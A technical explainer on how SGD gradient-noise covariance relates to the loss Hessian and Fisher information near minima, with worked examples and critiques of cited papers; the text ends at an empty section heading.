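# Gradient covariance, the Hessian and flat minima in deep learning

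## Gradient noise, curvature and the claim that links them

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic algorithm for training neural networks. It takes many small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits its training data. It computes each step from a small random sample of the data, which makes the step slightly wrong, and this error is called gradient noise. Two matrices describe the situation late in training. The gradient covariance gives the size and directions of the noise, and the Hessian gives the curvature of the loss. Since about 2017, some theorists have assumed that the two matrices are nearly equal close to a minimum of the loss, and have used this assumption to explain why networks trained with SGD work well on new data.

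### The loss, the SGD step and its noise

Collect the network's adjustable weights, its parameters, into one vector θ with d entries. For training example i, say an image with its label, the per-example loss ℓᵢ(θ) measures the error of the network's prediction. Squared error takes half the squared distance between prediction and target. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The training loss is the average over all N examples:

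L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Differentiating ℓᵢ gives the per-example gradient gᵢ, a vector of the rates at which the loss on example i changes with each parameter. The gradient of L, written g, is the average of the gᵢ. Ordinary gradient descent subtracts ηg from θ at each step, where the learning rate η sets the step length. At a minimum, no small change to θ lowers L, and g = 0. The individual gᵢ can still be nonzero there, as long as they average to zero.

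SGD replaces g with g_B, the average gradient over a random batch of B examples:

θ ← θ − η g_B = θ − η g − η (g_B − g)

The last bracket is the noise. It averages to zero over all possible batches, so SGD moves in the right direction on average, and the spread of the noise depends on how widely the per-example gradients scatter around their mean. The gradient covariance measures that scatter:

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (gᵢ − g)(gᵢ − g)ᵀ

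The gradient covariance C is a d × d matrix. For any unit vector v, vᵀCv is the variance, across training examples, of the slope of each example's loss in the direction v.

Averaging B independent draws divides the variance by B, so the noise in one SGD step has covariance C/B. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2017) also gives the exact factor for a batch with no repeated examples, which is (1/B − 1/N) applied to the covariance computed with N − 1 instead of N in the denominator. With 50,000 examples and batches of 128, this correction reduces the noise covariance by about 0.25%. With B = N the noise is zero, because the batch contains all the data and gives g exactly.

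After k steps, the steady part of the motion has covered a distance proportional to kη, and the random part has built up a covariance of roughly kη²C/B. For a fixed kη, the random part therefore depends on η and B only through the ratio η/B, which many authors call the noise scale. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this by training VGG11, an image-recognition network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, once with η = 0.001 and B = 128 and once with both values five times larger. The learning curves nearly coincided. They diverged when both values were multiplied by a large enough factor, and did so at a smaller factor when the training set was smaller.

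Some papers don't subtract the mean and work with the uncentred covariance, (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ. This matrix equals C + ggᵀ, so it matches C only where g = 0, and elsewhere it mixes the mean gradient with the noise. For example, suppose a network has one parameter θ that estimates the mean of two data points, 1 and 3, with loss ½(θ − xᵢ)². The per-example gradients are θ − 1 and θ − 3. At the minimum, θ = 2, they are +1 and −1, and both versions of the covariance equal 1. At θ = 5, the gradients are 4 and 2. Their variance is still 1, but the uncentred version is 10 because the mean gradient of 3 adds 9.

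### Curvature

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. Since L is an average, H is the average of the per-example Hessians, each of which holds the second derivatives of one ℓᵢ. Near a point θ₀ where the gradient is zero, the loss behaves like

L(θ₀ + δ) ≈ L(θ₀) + ½ δᵀHδ

so for a unit direction v the number vᵀHv gives the curvature along v. Every symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it acts as simple multiplication, and the multipliers are its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. For the Hessian the eigenvalues are the curvatures along the eigenvectors. At a minimum none of them is negative. A point with zero gradient and eigenvalues of both signs is a saddle, from which some directions lead down. C, by contrast, can never have a negative eigenvalue, since vᵀCv is a variance. That alone rules out equality between C and H wherever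 the loss curves downward in some direction.

H is also the rate at which the average gradient changes as the parameters move. People use this fact to compute with H in practice, since a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, compute the gradient at two points, one a small step from the current parameters along v and the other the same distance in the opposite direction. They subtract the two gradients and divide by the distance between the points. This approximates Hv with two gradient computations, and repeating it with well-chosen vectors gives an estimate of the whole distribution of eigenvalues. They did this for open language models with up to 100 billion parameters.

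Grosse's *Taylor Approximations*, a chapter of course notes from the University of Toronto, describes the typical Hessian late in training as having a few large positive eigenvalues, some small ones of either sign, and a great many at zero. The zeros arise because networks usually have more parameters than the task requires, so many changes to θ don't affect the loss. A large network more often has a connected surface of equally good solutions than the isolated lowest point that the word "minimum" suggests.

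### Sharp and flat minima

For a one-parameter loss L = ½hθ², moving 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by 0.005 if h = 1 and by 0.5 if h = 100. The minimum is flat when h is small and sharp when h is large. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) illustrated flat and sharp minima with a sketch in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, which reported that training with large batches led to sharper minima and lower test accuracy. Suppose the test loss has the same shape as the training loss but is shifted sideways by δ. If training ends at the minimum of the training loss, the generalisation gap, test loss minus training loss, is ½hδ², so the same shift produces a larger gap at a sharper minimum.

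The sketch takes for granted that the two curves share a shape, and that δ is about the same in both valleys. The curvature h fixes neither of these. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2020), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, make this their complaint against attempts to predict the gap from curvature alone: the discrepancy between training and test data is one ingredient, the sensitivity of the loss to that discrepancy is another, and H supplies only the sensitivity. (Keskar and colleagues use "generalization gap" for something else, the drop in test accuracy between small-batch and large-batch training.)

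The Hessian H of a model with d parameters has d eigenvalues, each the curvature in one direction, and papers summarize them as a single number in different ways. The trace Tr H is their sum, the largest eigenvalue λ₁ is the curvature in the steepest direction, and the Frobenius norm ‖H‖_F is the square root of the sum of their squares. At any minimum, λ₁ ≤ ‖H‖_F ≤ Tr H ≤ dλ₁. With millions of parameters these bounds are loose, and the three measures can rank the same two minima differently. For example, minimum A might have one eigenvalue of 100 and ten thousand of 0.01, while minimum B has fifty eigenvalues of 10 and the rest zero. The largest eigenvalues are 100 for A and 10 for B, and the Frobenius norms are about 100 and 71, so A is sharper by both measures. By trace, B is sharper, with 500 against 200 for A. The claim that SGD reaches "flatter" minima is therefore ambiguous unless the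 measure is specified. Jastrzębski and colleagues used Tr H in their theory but measured λ₁ and ‖H‖_F in their experiments, because the trace took too much computation.

### Why the two matrices are different objects

Thomas and colleagues call C a noise matrix and H a curvature matrix. C measures how the gradient varies across examples at fixed parameters, while H measures how the average gradient changes as the parameters move, with the data fixed. The definitions don't link the two. When estimating a mean from the points 1 and 3, H = 1, because the second derivative of the loss ½(θ − xᵢ)² is 1 whatever the data. At the minimum, θ = 2, C also happens to be 1. If the points are instead 0 and 4, the minimum is still at θ = 2, but the gradients there are +2 and −2, so C rises to 4 while H is still 1. Thomas and colleagues give a multidimensional version, in which H is the identity matrix and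 C is the covariance of the data, and the two do not converge with more data.

C can also vanish where H does not. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) points out that if a non-negative loss reaches zero on every training example, then every gᵢ is zero and so is C, but H generally is not. Many modern networks are large enough to come close to this state, called interpolation.

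### Equality, proportionality and alignment

Claims linking C to H vary, and linear regression illustrates the range. Suppose a model predicts y from two inputs, only one of which is non-zero in each example. At the true parameters, the prediction error on example i is just the noise in its label, so gᵢ is the input vector times that noise, up to sign. With plenty of data, C is then the average of (label noise)² × xxᵀ, and H is the average of xxᵀ. The inputs are chosen so that H has curvatures 10 and 1 along the two axes.

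If the label noise has variance 1 for all examples, C also has entries 10 and 1, so C = H. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, assert that C and H are nearly equal for neural networks near a minimum. If the noise variance is 4 for all examples, C has entries 40 and 4, so C = 4H. Ziyin and colleagues describe proportionality, C = cH with an unknown constant c, as the common "Hessian approximation".

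Now let the variance be 1 for examples on the first axis and 4 for those on the second, so that C has entries 10 and 4. C and H still have the same eigenvectors, and the steepest direction is still the noisiest, but C is no longer a constant multiple of H. The two matrices are still aligned, which in general means that they share their main directions, perhaps only roughly.

Thomas and colleagues use two numbers to distinguish these cases: the ratio of the traces, which compares overall size, and the cosine similarity Tr(CH)/(‖C‖_F‖H‖_F), which compares shape. They are both 1 only if C = H, but proportionality requires only the cosine to be 1. In the aligned case above, the cosine is 0.96 even though the noise per unit of curvature is four times greater along the flatter axis. Large eigenvalues dominate the cosine, so a high value gives little information about the flat directions, which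 are nearly all the directions in a big network.

Arguments about SGD lean on these relations to very different degrees. Jastrzębski and colleagues assume C = H outright in order to derive how the final loss depends on η/B and Tr H. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, need far less for their account of how SGD leaves a minimum. Writing u₁ for the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, they ask that

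u₁ᵀCu₁ / Tr C ≥ a λ₁ / Tr H

for some positive constant a. In words, the share of the noise that falls along the steepest direction must be at least a fixed fraction of the share of the curvature that falls there. The aligned example passes with a of about 0.79, and the condition puts no limit on how the rest of the noise is distributed. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, likewise get by with a lower bound on a form of alignment. Evidence that C ≠ H would sink a derivation that assumes equality and could leave these other arguments untouched.

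There is reason to doubt that C and H are exactly equal in general, because they have different units. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, observe that C scales with the square of the loss and H with the loss itself. Switching cross-entropy from natural logarithms to bits multiplies H by 1.44 and C by 2.08, so the two can be equal in at most one choice of units. Strict proportionality, C = cH, can still hold if c carries the units of loss, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so their conclusion that the scaling rules it out goes a little too far. But c cannot be a universal number.

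### Conventions that differ between papers

Here C is centred and is not divided by the batch size B, so the noise in one step has covariance C/B. Papers use different conventions, so the same letter can stand for matrices that differ by a factor of several hundred.

| Work | Symbol | Includes 1/B? | Mean gradient subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jastrzębski and colleagues | C | no | yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Σ | yes, but not when they compare it with H | yes |
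| Thomas and colleagues | C (S for the centred matrix) | no | not in C |
| Xie and colleagues | C | yes | yes, then neglected near a minimum |
| Ziyin and colleagues | C | yes | yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Σ | no | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | C | yes | yes, then neglected near a minimum |

Xie and colleagues therefore write C ≈ H/B for what Jastrzębski and colleagues write as C = H. Checking how each side of a formula changes with batch size catches most confusions. If a formula sets the noise in one step equal to H with no B anywhere, doubling the batch would halve the left side and leave the right side unchanged.

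### From curvature-shaped noise to generalisation

The claim that C matches H near a minimum matters because it is used to explain why SGD often produces networks that do better on test data than full-batch gradient descent does, even when both fit the training set. In the full argument, set out by Zhu and colleagues, the match makes the noise strongest in the directions where the loss curves most. Noise of this shape drives SGD out of sharp minima and leaves it in flat ones, which generalise better. Xie and colleagues make the strongest version of the argument, deriving that SGD favours flat minima exponentially more than sharp ones.

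The claim that gradient noise leads SGD to flat minima is separate from the claim that flat minima generalise better, and either could be false while the other is true. Noise could steer SGD to flat minima that generalise no better than sharp ones, or flat minima could generalise better but SGD could find them for reasons unrelated to noise. Grosse (2022) lists the two claims separately in the lecture slides *Implicit Regularization and Bayesian Inference* and remarks that "it's notoriously hard to fit everything together rigorously".

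In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) directly challenge the claim that the noise leads to flat minima. They study a network made only of matrix multiplications, for which they can calculate exactly which minimum an idealised version of SGD selects. It selects the minimum where the batch gradients fluctuate least, which is the one with the smallest Tr C. If C were the same multiple of H at every minimum, this would also be the flattest minimum, the one with the smallest Tr H. In their model, the selected minimum is the flattest only when the label noise is equally strong in every output dimension. Otherwise it is sharper, and it can be arbitrarily sharp even though much flatter solutions fit the data equally well.

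Other steps in the argument therefore depend on the relation between the gradient covariance C and the Hessian H. The usual justification for this relation comes from classical statistics and uses a third matrix, the Fisher information, which equals both C and H under certain conditions. Zhang and colleagues argue that trained deep networks typically violate those conditions.

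## The likelihood argument for equality and its conditions

The argument that C ≈ H is based on the Fisher identity, an equation about probability models that holds regardless of the training labels. Several approximations lead from the identity to C and H, and each holds only under some condition on the loss, the network or the amount of data.

### The Fisher identity

Suppose the network's output gives a probability p(y|x, θ) to each possible label y of an input x, and the loss on an example is ℓ = −log p(y|x, θ), with natural logarithms. This is a log-likelihood loss, and cross-entropy is the standard case. Write ∇ for the vector of derivatives with respect to θ and ∇² for the matrix of second derivatives. For every θ, the probabilities of all the labels add up to one:

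Σ_y p(y|x, θ) = 1

The right-hand side never changes, so every derivative of the left-hand side is zero. Because ∇p = p ∇log p, differentiating once gives

Σ_y p ∇log p = 0

In other words, the gradient of the loss averages to zero over labels that come from the model's own predictions. Differentiating again, with the product rule, gives

Σ_y p (∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ + Σ_y p ∇²log p = 0

Since ℓ = −log p, the first sum is the average of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ and the second is minus the average of ∇²ℓ. Therefore

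E_model[∇ℓ ∇ℓᵀ] = E_model[∇²ℓ]

where E_model is the average over labels that the model generates for x. This is the Fisher identity. For continuous labels the sums become integrals, and the proof also needs differentiation under the integral to be valid. Averaging either side over the training inputs gives the Fisher information F. The identity holds at every θ, including the random values at which training starts.

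C and H both use the labels in the training set, whereas F uses labels that the model generates. To estimate F, one can draw a label from the model's prediction for each training input and average the outer products of the resulting gradients, which takes about as much compute as using the real labels. Many machine-learning papers use the real labels and call the result the empirical Fisher. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) point out that this is not an estimate of F, because the training labels don't come from the model's distribution. The empirical Fisher is the uncentred covariance, so Thomas and colleagues refuse to use the name.

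### From the identity to C ≈ H

Zhu and colleagues get from C to H in a single chain. Write U for the uncentred covariance, θ for the current parameters, and θ* for the true parameters, at which the model reproduces the true distribution of labels given inputs. Let F∞ and H∞ be the Fisher information and the Hessian averaged over unlimited data. The chain is then

C(θ) ≈ U(θ) ≈ U(θ*) ≈ F∞(θ*) = H∞(θ*) ≈ H(θ*) ≈ H(θ)

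| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| C(θ) ≈ U(θ) | The mean gradient is small next to the scatter of the per-example gradients |
| U(θ) ≈ U(θ*) and H(θ*) ≈ H(θ) | Training has brought θ close to θ*, and both matrices change smoothly in between |
| U(θ*) ≈ F∞(θ*) and H∞(θ*) ≈ H(θ*) | The training set is large enough for its averages to match those over unlimited data |
| F∞(θ*) = H∞(θ*) | The loss is a log-likelihood, and θ* exists (realisability) |

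The equality holds because real labels and model-generated labels have the same distribution at θ*, so the Fisher identity applies to real labels too.

The version in the appendix of Jastrzębski and colleagues stays at θ throughout, which makes it easier to see what could go wrong. Differentiating −log p twice gives, for any example and any θ,

∇²ℓ = ∇ℓ ∇ℓᵀ − (1/p) ∇²p

Averaged over the training set, this becomes

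H = U − R, with R = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/pᵢ) ∇²pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the label of example i. No approximation has entered yet. The uncentred covariance differs from the Hessian by R and nothing else, so the argument succeeds if R is small. If the true label probabilities are p(y|x, θ), the expected contribution of an input x to R is Σ_y p (1/p) ∇²p. The factors of p cancel and leave the second derivative of Σ_y p, which is zero because the sum is always one. R is then a sample average of something with mean zero, and it shrinks as N grows. Without realisability the factors of p don't cancel, and more data brings R closer to some value that need not be zero.

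Of these conditions, the small mean gradient has the most direct support. Zhu and colleagues measured it in a network with 11,330 parameters, trained on 1,200 images of clothing, 200 of which had random labels. Late in training, the typical size of the noise exceeded the size of the mean gradient. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude from a similar comparison that the matrix ggᵀ is negligible next to U. That doesn't quite follow, because the sizes are totals over all directions, while ggᵀ is concentrated in the direction of g. Suppose g has length 1 and the per-example gradients have a total variance of 100, but a variance of only 0.01 in the direction of g. The mean gradient is then small compared with the total noise, but in the direction of g, U is 1.01 and C is 0.01. The problem disappears at an exact minimum, where g = 0.

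### Why the loss must be a log-likelihood

Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies C by 100 but H only by 10, so C = H becomes C = 10H. SGD still takes the same steps if the learning rate falls by a factor of 10. Whether C equals H therefore depends partly on the scale chosen for the loss.

The Fisher identity fixes the scale of the loss because its proof uses Σ_y p = 1. If ℓ is a log-likelihood loss, the numbers e^(−ℓ) for the different labels add up to one. If two labels have probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, the same sum for 10ℓ is 0.3¹⁰ + 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, so 10ℓ is not minus the logarithm of any set of probabilities. The logarithm must be natural for the same reason. The likelihood argument therefore answers the objection about units from Zhang and colleagues by identifying the one unit of loss in which equality is possible.

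Squared error corresponds to the log-likelihood of a normal distribution with variance 1, so it has the right scale only if the targets also scatter around the predictions with variance 1. Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, makes H and C differ for another reason. It adds ½γ|θ|² to the loss, which raises every eigenvalue of H by γ but leaves C unchanged at any given θ, because every per-example gradient shifts by the same vector γθ. In directions where the data contribute almost no curvature, H is about γ while C can be close to zero.

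### A model with one logit

The smallest classifier has a single parameter z, called a logit, and gives label 1 the probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for every input. The derivative of the loss with respect to z is q − y, where the label y is 1 or 0, and the second derivative is q(1 − q) for both labels. The Hessian and the Fisher information are therefore equal at every q.

Suppose 30% of the examples in a large dataset have label 1. The per-example gradient is q − 1 for those examples and q for the rest. Changing q shifts both values by the same amount, so their variance is always 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The mean gradient is q − 0.3, so the uncentred second moment is 0.21 + (q − 0.3)².

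| Model probability q | Centred C | Uncentred covariance | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.294 | 0.0099 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.09 |

C equals H at q = 0.3, where the model's probability matches the true frequency, and again at q = 0.7, but only because q(1 − q) is symmetric about 0.5. The uncentred covariance also equals H at q = 0.5, even though the model's predictions there are uninformative, because both labels give a squared gradient of ¼ and so the training labels make no difference. Kunstner and colleagues mention this coincidence because they start their logistic regression experiments at uniform predictions, where the empirical Fisher looks better than it is.

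The equality generally fails when the label is fixed, as it is for a particular training image. If the model gives the correct label probability q, the squared gradient is (1 − q)² and the curvature is q(1 − q), so their ratio is (1 − q)/q. At q = 0.99 the squared gradient is about 1/99 of the curvature. At q = 0.01, a confident mistake, it is 99 times the curvature. The two are equal at q = 0.5, but a network that is training successfully has few examples there. C can therefore come close to H over a whole dataset only if the excess curvature from the many well-fitted examples roughly cancels the excess squared gradient from the few bad mistakes.

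### Being at a minimum is not enough

The likelihood argument needs θ to be near the true parameters θ*. Other accounts often weaken this condition and require only that θ be near a minimum. Zhu and colleagues cite a chapter of Pawitan's statistics textbook for the equality of F and H at the true parameter, and Xie and colleagues cite the same chapter for their near-equality "near minima". Kunstner and colleagues object to this change. A minimum is the best setting the model can reach on the training data, but it can still get the distribution of labels wrong.

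They list two requirements for the empirical Fisher to approach F, and with it the Hessian, at the minimum. The model must be able to reproduce the true label distribution, and there must be enough data for training to find the parameters that do so. To show what happens when the first requirement fails, they fit logistic regression, a linear classifier, to 1,000 points from two classes, each normally distributed in the plane. Logistic regression is correct if both classes have the same covariance, and in that case the empirical Fisher at the minimum closely matches F. They then give the classes different covariances, either by spreading one class out more than the other or by stretching the two along different diagonals. The empirical Fisher at the minimum now has the wrong shape, and more data would not fix it. For logistic regression F equals H, so the empirical Fisher also gets the curvature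 wrong.

The misspecified classifiers got at least 85% of points correct, compared with 73% for the correctly specified one. High accuracy is thus no evidence for realisability. The Fisher argument requires all the probabilities to be right, and a classifier can be accurate without meeting that condition because accuracy depends only on which label has the highest probability.

The mean-estimation problem of Thomas and colleagues, where H is the identity matrix and C is the covariance of the data, is an even simpler counterexample. It is a maximum-likelihood problem for a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and identity covariance, so F is the identity too. With more data, the sample mean approaches the true mean at a rate of 1/√N, but C converges to the true covariance of the data, which need not be the identity. When it isn't, the model's variance assumption is false, and no choice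 of θ can correct it because θ controls only the mean. If the data do have identity covariance, C and H agree in the limit, as the theory requires.

Both counterexamples are deliberately small. They show that being at a minimum does not guarantee C ≈ H, but they do not show how large the error is in a deep network, which can represent far more distributions than a linear classifier.

### Enough data for the capacity of the model

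A flexible network may be able to satisfy realisability, but flexibility makes the other requirement harder to meet. Suppose a model assigns label 1 a probability of 0.99 on each of 100 binary-labelled examples, of which 99 have label 1 and one has label 0. If all the examples share one logit, the mean gradient is zero and C = H = 0.0099. This equality depends on the one misclassified example, which contributes 0.0098 of the 0.0099 in C.

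If each example instead has its own logit, as a very flexible network can roughly arrange, and the predictions stay the same, the traces of U and H still match, at 0.0099 each, but the matrices differ. U is 99 times H in the direction of the odd example's logit and 1/99 of H in each of the other 99 directions. The Fisher identity holds on average over labels, but only one label contributes to each of these directions.

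The flexible model will also not stay in this state. The odd example has by far the largest gradient, and training can change its logit until the model gives its label a probability of 0.99 too. The trace of H is then still 0.0099, but the trace of U has fallen to 0.0001. A network that memorises its training labels no longer makes the mistakes that would have kept C as large as H. Kunstner and colleagues make the same point about deep networks in general. They note that these networks can fit their training data almost perfectly even with regularisation, so the per-example gradients, and therefore the empirical Fisher, come close to zero.

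In the limit of exact interpolation, C vanishes while H generally does not, as Ziyin and colleagues also stress. With squared error, this can happen at finite weights. With cross-entropy, exact interpolation requires an infinite logit, because the probability q must be exactly 1. H also shrinks as q approaches 1, since q(1 − q) goes to zero, but C shrinks faster. At q = 0.999, C/H is 1/999.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a general objection. Each training input has one fixed label, so a model that reproduces the training distribution must give that label probability 1, which requires infinite weights. They conclude that the Fisher approximation is invalid for any solution with finite weights. This conclusion is too strong. A model with finite weights can't reproduce the training distribution exactly, but C can still equal H, because equality requires only that R, an average over all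 the examples, is zero. In the single-logit model, every input can have a fixed label and C still equals H at q = 0.3, because the model predicts the same label distribution for every input. Networks vary in how well they can distinguish their training inputs, and the objection gets stronger as networks get larger.

### F is closer to H than to C

The likelihood argument links C to H through F, and the link between F and H is much stronger than the link between C and F. The Gauss-Newton matrix G is H without the terms that contain second derivatives of the network's output. For cross-entropy and squared error, G equals F because the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output doesn't depend on the label, as in the one-logit model, so it makes no difference whether the label comes from the data or from the model.

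The dropped part, H − G, multiplies the second derivatives of each output by the residual, the error of that output on that example. Kunstner and colleagues use this to show that, in any direction, H and F differ by at most the sum of the residuals times a bound on the curvature of the network's output. F therefore approaches H as the network fits its training labels, even if those labels don't follow the model's predicted distribution. For linear models, whose outputs have second derivatives of zero, F equals H at every θ.

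U has no comparable link to F. With squared error and a single output f, F is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ, while U is the average of r²∇f∇fᵀ, where r is the residual. As the residuals shrink, F approaches H, but U goes to zero and becomes a poor approximation of F.

Some authors defend the empirical Fisher differently, as a Gauss-Newton matrix. They split the loss −log p into the logarithm and the probability p, and drop the second derivatives of p instead of those of the network's output. Kunstner and colleagues agree that the algebra is correct but not that it justifies the empirical Fisher. The dropped term is −R, from the exact equation above. An ordinary Gauss-Newton approximation is good because the factor multiplying the dropped derivatives goes to zero as the fit improves, but here that factor is 1/p, which is never smaller than 1.

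### How mismatch limits the distance between C and H

Thomas and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing condition of realisability with an inequality. They take C to be uncentred, so their C is U here. Let P be the true joint distribution of inputs and labels, and let Q be the distribution with the same inputs but with labels from the model. F and H average the same second derivatives, over Q and over P respectively. F and U average the same outer products, again over Q and over P. Both differences are therefore averages weighted by P − Q, and a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) gives

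‖F − H‖² ≤ β₁ D and ‖F − U‖² ≤ β₂ D

with D = Σ (P − Q)²/Q

All norms are Frobenius norms. D is the chi-squared divergence, which is zero when the model is right and grows with the mismatch. β₁ and β₂ are the averages over Q of the squared norms of the per-example Hessian and of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ. Combining the two bounds gives ‖U − H‖² ≤ 2(β₁ + β₂)D. (Thomas and colleagues print the constant without the 2, which the combination doesn't deliver in general.)

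Thomas and colleagues warn that D is only loosely related to the training loss, because of the division by Q. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that C is approaching H. For a fixed label with model probability q, D is (1 − q)/q, the same as the ratio in the one-logit example. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on every example, the average cross-entropy and D are both 0.010. If that probability drops to 0.0001 on one example in a thousand, the loss roughly doubles to 0.019, while D rises a thousandfold to 10.

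Since these are upper bounds, a large D doesn't prove that the matrices are far apart. A small D limits only their absolute difference, so their ratio can still be very large when both matrices are small. In the one-logit model at q = 0.99 with a fixed label, the bound on the difference between F and U is 0.00985 and the actual difference is 0.0098, yet U is only 1/99 of H.

### Alignment without equality

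Those who use curvature-shaped noise to explain SGD can concede most of this and fall back on alignment, which may survive where equality fails. Zhu and colleagues built this reply into their paper, alongside the likelihood argument. They consider a two-class problem with squared error and a network with one hidden layer, piecewise-linear units and fixed output weights. They also clip the output to lie between δ and 1 − δ, so that it always misses its label, 0 or 1, by at least δ. Near a minimum where no output misses by more than δ + ε, they prove that in every direction v

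δ² vᵀHv ≤ vᵀUv ≤ (δ + ε)² vᵀHv

The proof does not use a likelihood or true parameters. In the accompanying experiment, δ is 0.001, so when ε is much smaller than δ, the covariance is about a millionth of the Hessian. Equality therefore fails, but the two matrices are almost perfectly aligned, and the paper's condition on the share of noise along the steepest direction holds. The result depends heavily on the clipping, which forces every residual into the same narrow band, whereas a real network fits some examples thousands of times better than others.

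The example with 100 separate logits shows why the spread of residuals matters. H has the same curvature in every direction, while U has nearly all of its weight in the direction of the one mistake, so their cosine similarity is only 0.10. In general, U and G, the Gauss-Newton part of H, are built from the same derivatives of the network's output, but U weights each example by its squared error and G weights it by the curvature of the loss. These weights average out and the matrices align if badly fitted examples push the parameters in much the same directions as well-fitted ones. If they push in different directions, as with the separate logits, the matrices are neither equal nor aligned. Which case applies depends on the network and the data, and can't be determined from the Fisher identity.

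Measurements on trained networks mostly support alignment. *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) notes that even a slight deviation between predictions and labels can break the equality in theory, but that experiments still find strong alignment near a minimum. Some recent theory relies only on approximate alignment. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026), which compares SGD with a variant that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, bases its noise model on a theorem that the curvature along a direction determines how much the gradient varies there, to within constant factors.

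The likelihood argument is still in use. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) states its condition and relates the noise to the Fisher information only at the correctly specified parameters. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, derive equations for the average and spread of the parameters across many SGD runs, and use the Fisher identity to explain why gradient noise late in training should have covariance H/B. In their appendix, they assume that a model close to convergence matches the data distribution, which is the step that Kunstner and colleagues dispute. In the main text, though, they note that the condition can fail and that, if the targets contain no noise, the gradient covariance vanishes at an interpolating minimum. One of their own test networks learns noiseless targets, and in all their numerical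 experiments they computed the covariance directly instead of substituting the Hessian.

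## How closely the two matrices match in trained networks

Only measurement can show whether badly fitted examples push the parameters in the same directions as well-fitted ones. The full matrices are too big to compute for large networks, so researchers either work with very small networks or compare the matrices only along selected directions. They then summarize the comparison in one or two numbers, which can suggest a close match even when the matrices differ in important ways.

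### What each comparison detects

The ratio of traces compares only the scale of two matrices, and a test problem from Thomas and colleagues shows how much this leaves out. They took a quadratic loss in 20 dimensions with curvatures 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 400, and added gradient noise with three covariance matrices of different shapes but the same trace. They counted the steps that SGD and Newton's method needed to bring the expected loss within 0.01 of its minimum. Newton's method multiplies each gradient by H⁻¹, so it takes longer steps in flat directions. The cosines in the table follow from the curvatures.

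| Noise covariance | Cosine with H | SGD steps | Newton steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to H | 1 | 2,090 | 29 |
| Equal in all directions | 0.75 | 1,941 | 315 |
| Proportional to H⁻¹ | 0.02 | 1,731 | 2,663 |

The ratio of traces is the same in all three rows. The shape of the noise makes little difference to SGD here, but Newton's method needs about 90 times as many steps when the noise is concentrated in the flat directions.

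Noise with no preferred direction already has a cosine of 0.75 with H in this problem, so a cosine means little without a baseline. One baseline comes from rotating C at random, which keeps its eigenvalues but scrambles its directions. Averaged over all rotations, the cosine is

Tr C · Tr H / (d ‖C‖_F ‖H‖_F)

For the 20-dimensional H and a rotated copy of itself, this gives 0.57. The baseline is far lower when a few large eigenvalues stand out among thousands of small ones, as they do in neural networks. For a matrix with ten eigenvalues of 10 and 4,000 of 0.01, the baseline is about 0.005.

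A cosine near 1 in a network is thus good evidence that the main directions coincide, but it may reflect only those directions. Suppose H is the matrix with 4,010 eigenvalues, and C has the same eigenvectors and the same ten large eigenvalues, but 0.1 instead of 0.01 in the other 4,000 directions. The cosine is 0.98, even though the noise per unit of curvature is ten times higher in those 4,000 directions than in the steep ones. The ratio of traces is 3.6, which wrongly suggests that the scales differ along the steep directions too.

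Comparing the matrices one direction at a time avoids this averaging. For each eigenvector vᵢ of H, one plots the noise variance vᵢᵀCvᵢ against the curvature λᵢ. On logarithmic axes, proportionality gives a line of slope 1, and any other power law gives a line with a different slope. The variances are the diagonal entries of C in the basis of H's eigenvectors. The plot ignores the off-diagonal entries, which are all zero only if the two matrices share their eigenvectors. For example, suppose H has curvatures 10 and 1, and C has diagonal entries 10 and 1 in the same basis but off-diagonal entries of 3. The points lie exactly on a line of slope 1, but the cosine between the matrices is 0.92 and the noisiest direction is 17 degrees away from the direction of highest curvature.

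The diagonal entries in the original coordinates, one for each weight, take less computation but are much less informative. If C and H are 2×2 matrices with 1 on the diagonal, and the off-diagonal entries are 0.9 in C and −0.9 in H, the diagonals are identical and the cosine between them is 1. But the noisiest direction is perpendicular to the direction of highest curvature, and the cosine between the full matrices is only 0.10.

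### Full matrices in small classifiers

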